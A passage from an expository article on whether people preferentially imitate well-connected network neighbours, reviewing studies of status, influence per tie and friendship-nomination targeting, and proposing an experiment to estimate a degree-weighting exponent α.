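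Participants paid more attention to high-status central players and imitated them more consistently. The central player had three ties in both treatments, so the number of ties can't explain the difference. This supports the idea that status attracts imitation, but suggests that degree is at best a proxy for status. In a star network, α has no effect because the outer players have only the hub to look at. Eckel and colleagues therefore show that status changes how readily people copy someone they can already see, which would belong to the model's adoption step. Testing whether status also affects whom people look at requires a network in which each person has several neighbours.

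### Many ties or more influence per tie

Even if people choose whom to copy at random, the well connected spread their behaviour further, because more people can see it. The approximate formula given earlier puts the number of consultations a person receives in proportion to k^(1+α). Suppose people with 10 ties each prompt one other person to adopt a behaviour, on average. Whether those with 100 ties have more influence per tie depends on how many adoptions they prompt:

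| Adoptions prompted by a person with 100 ties | Effect per tie, compared with a person with 10 ties | Implied α |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About a third | −0.5 |
| 10 | The same | 0 |
| 32 | About three times as large | 0.5 |

The calculation assumes that people are equally willing to adopt a strategy no matter whose example they follow. A field study can't test this assumption from total spread alone, because it also needs to show how spread grows with the number of ties.

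In *Everyone's an Influencer*, Eytan Bakshy and colleagues (2011) tracked 74 million instances of link sharing started by 1.6 million Twitter users over two months in 2009. The largest chains of reposting tended to start from users who had many followers and whose earlier posts had spread widely, but predictions of which user or link would start a large chain were unreliable. Users with more followers also have more people who could repost their links, so their larger chains aren't evidence that people prefer to repost popular users.

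An experiment by Edoardo Airoldi and Nicholas Christakis (2024) is more optimistic about targeting the well connected. They mapped the social ties of 24,702 people in 176 villages in Honduras and gave some households a 22-month health education programme. They chose the households at random in some villages and by friendship nomination in others, picking random people and then selecting friends of theirs. Because people with many ties appear on many lists of friends, friendship nomination tends to reach better-connected people without mapping the whole network. Villages where it was used needed fewer households in the programme to reach a given level of uptake. Knowledge spread more easily than behaviour.

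The findings of the two studies can both hold, because choosing many well-connected people can raise average spread even if nobody can predict which of them will be influential. The settings also differ: relationships in a village involve personal contact, while following an account takes almost no effort. Friendship nomination works even without degree weighting (α = 0), because the people it selects have more neighbours to influence. Its success is therefore not evidence for degree-weighted choice either.

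Sinan Aral and Dylan Walker (2012), in *Identifying Influential and Susceptible Members of Social Networks*, came closer to measuring influence per tie. In their experiment with 1.3 million Facebook users, an application sent messages about its users' activity to randomly selected friends. Randomising the recipients separates influence from the tendency of friends to be alike. Men were more influential than women, younger people were more easily influenced than older people, and married people were the least easily influenced. Influential people were also less easily influenced themselves, and they tended to be connected to one another.

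Those results show that some ties carry more influence than others for reasons unrelated to the number of ties. They also resemble Szolnoki and Szabó's unequal teaching activity, where influence depends on the person rather than the position. The clustering of influential people also matters for the model, because cooperation in several of the earlier simulations depended on how much contact influential players had with each other. However, adopting an application isn't cooperation, because the user doesn't give up anything to benefit somebody else.

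### How to estimate α

None of these studies estimated the influence exponent. *Experimental Evidence on the Relation between Network Centrality and Individual Choice* (Choi, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring how network position affects imitation. In each of 40 rounds, participants in 32 groups of 25 chose how much effort to make, in games where the best choice depended on their position in the network. After each round, they could see everyone's choices and payoffs.

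Choi and colleagues fitted a model in which person i gives person j a weight proportional to

exp(−δ × difference in degree + λ × j's payoff)

and then moves towards the weighted average of everybody's previous choices. Both degree and payoff run from 0 to 1. The estimates were δ = 13.7 and λ = 5.1, so people gave more weight to those with high payoffs and much more weight to those whose degree was similar to their own. For a person with the lowest degree, somebody with the same degree and the lowest payoff counts about 5,200 times as much as a hub with the highest payoff.

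This doesn't rule out a preference for hubs. Copying people in a similar position was sensible in this game, since a choice that suited a hub could be wrong for someone with few ties. The model also has no term that favours high degree in itself, so it could not have detected such a preference. Because people saw everybody in the network, the estimates don't apply directly to a choice among one's own neighbours. Adding α × log(k_j) to the exponent and limiting the sum to neighbours would make the model a test of degree-weighted choice, similar to Overgoor and colleagues' method for studying new ties.

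Such a test needs a record of whom people consult, and actions alone rarely reveal it. If three of a player's neighbours defect and the player then defects, the data don't show which neighbour the player followed, if any. An experiment could get around this by charging for information, as Kovářík and colleagues did. Before each round, a player could choose one neighbour whose action and payoff to see, with each neighbour's number of ties shown next to its label.

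Displaying neighbours' ties matters because people may not know or care how many ties their neighbours have. In some of Kovářík and colleagues' groups, the network was hidden at first, and players had to buy information about the network beyond their own neighbours to see their neighbours' ties. About 45% of the players in those groups did so. Some of them probably wanted to predict what their neighbours would do next, so the share who would use this information to decide whom to copy may be smaller.

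Estimating α would not take many choices. For a player whose neighbours have 20, 4, 2 and 2 ties, 100 independent choices would give a standard error of about 0.11 if the true value is near 0, which is precise enough to distinguish uniform choice from α = 1. But repeated choices by the same person are not independent, so a real experiment would need many participants making a few choices each.

A careful design would also assign the displayed degrees at random, separately from payoffs. Otherwise players might pick a hub because it earns more in total. Varying whether payoffs are visible would show whether people turn to popularity only when they can't see success, as in the quiz. Testing whether α applies to cooperation would require a real dilemma, in which following a cooperating hub costs players money.

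Field data could give a second estimate if they included the same kind of record. *Transmission networks of long-term and short-term knowledge in a foraging society* (Jang and Redhead, 2025) distinguishes learning a skill over a long period from sharing information about where to find food. The influence exponent could well differ between the two, since a person might learn a skill from a respected expert but ask whoever was in the forest that morning where to find food.
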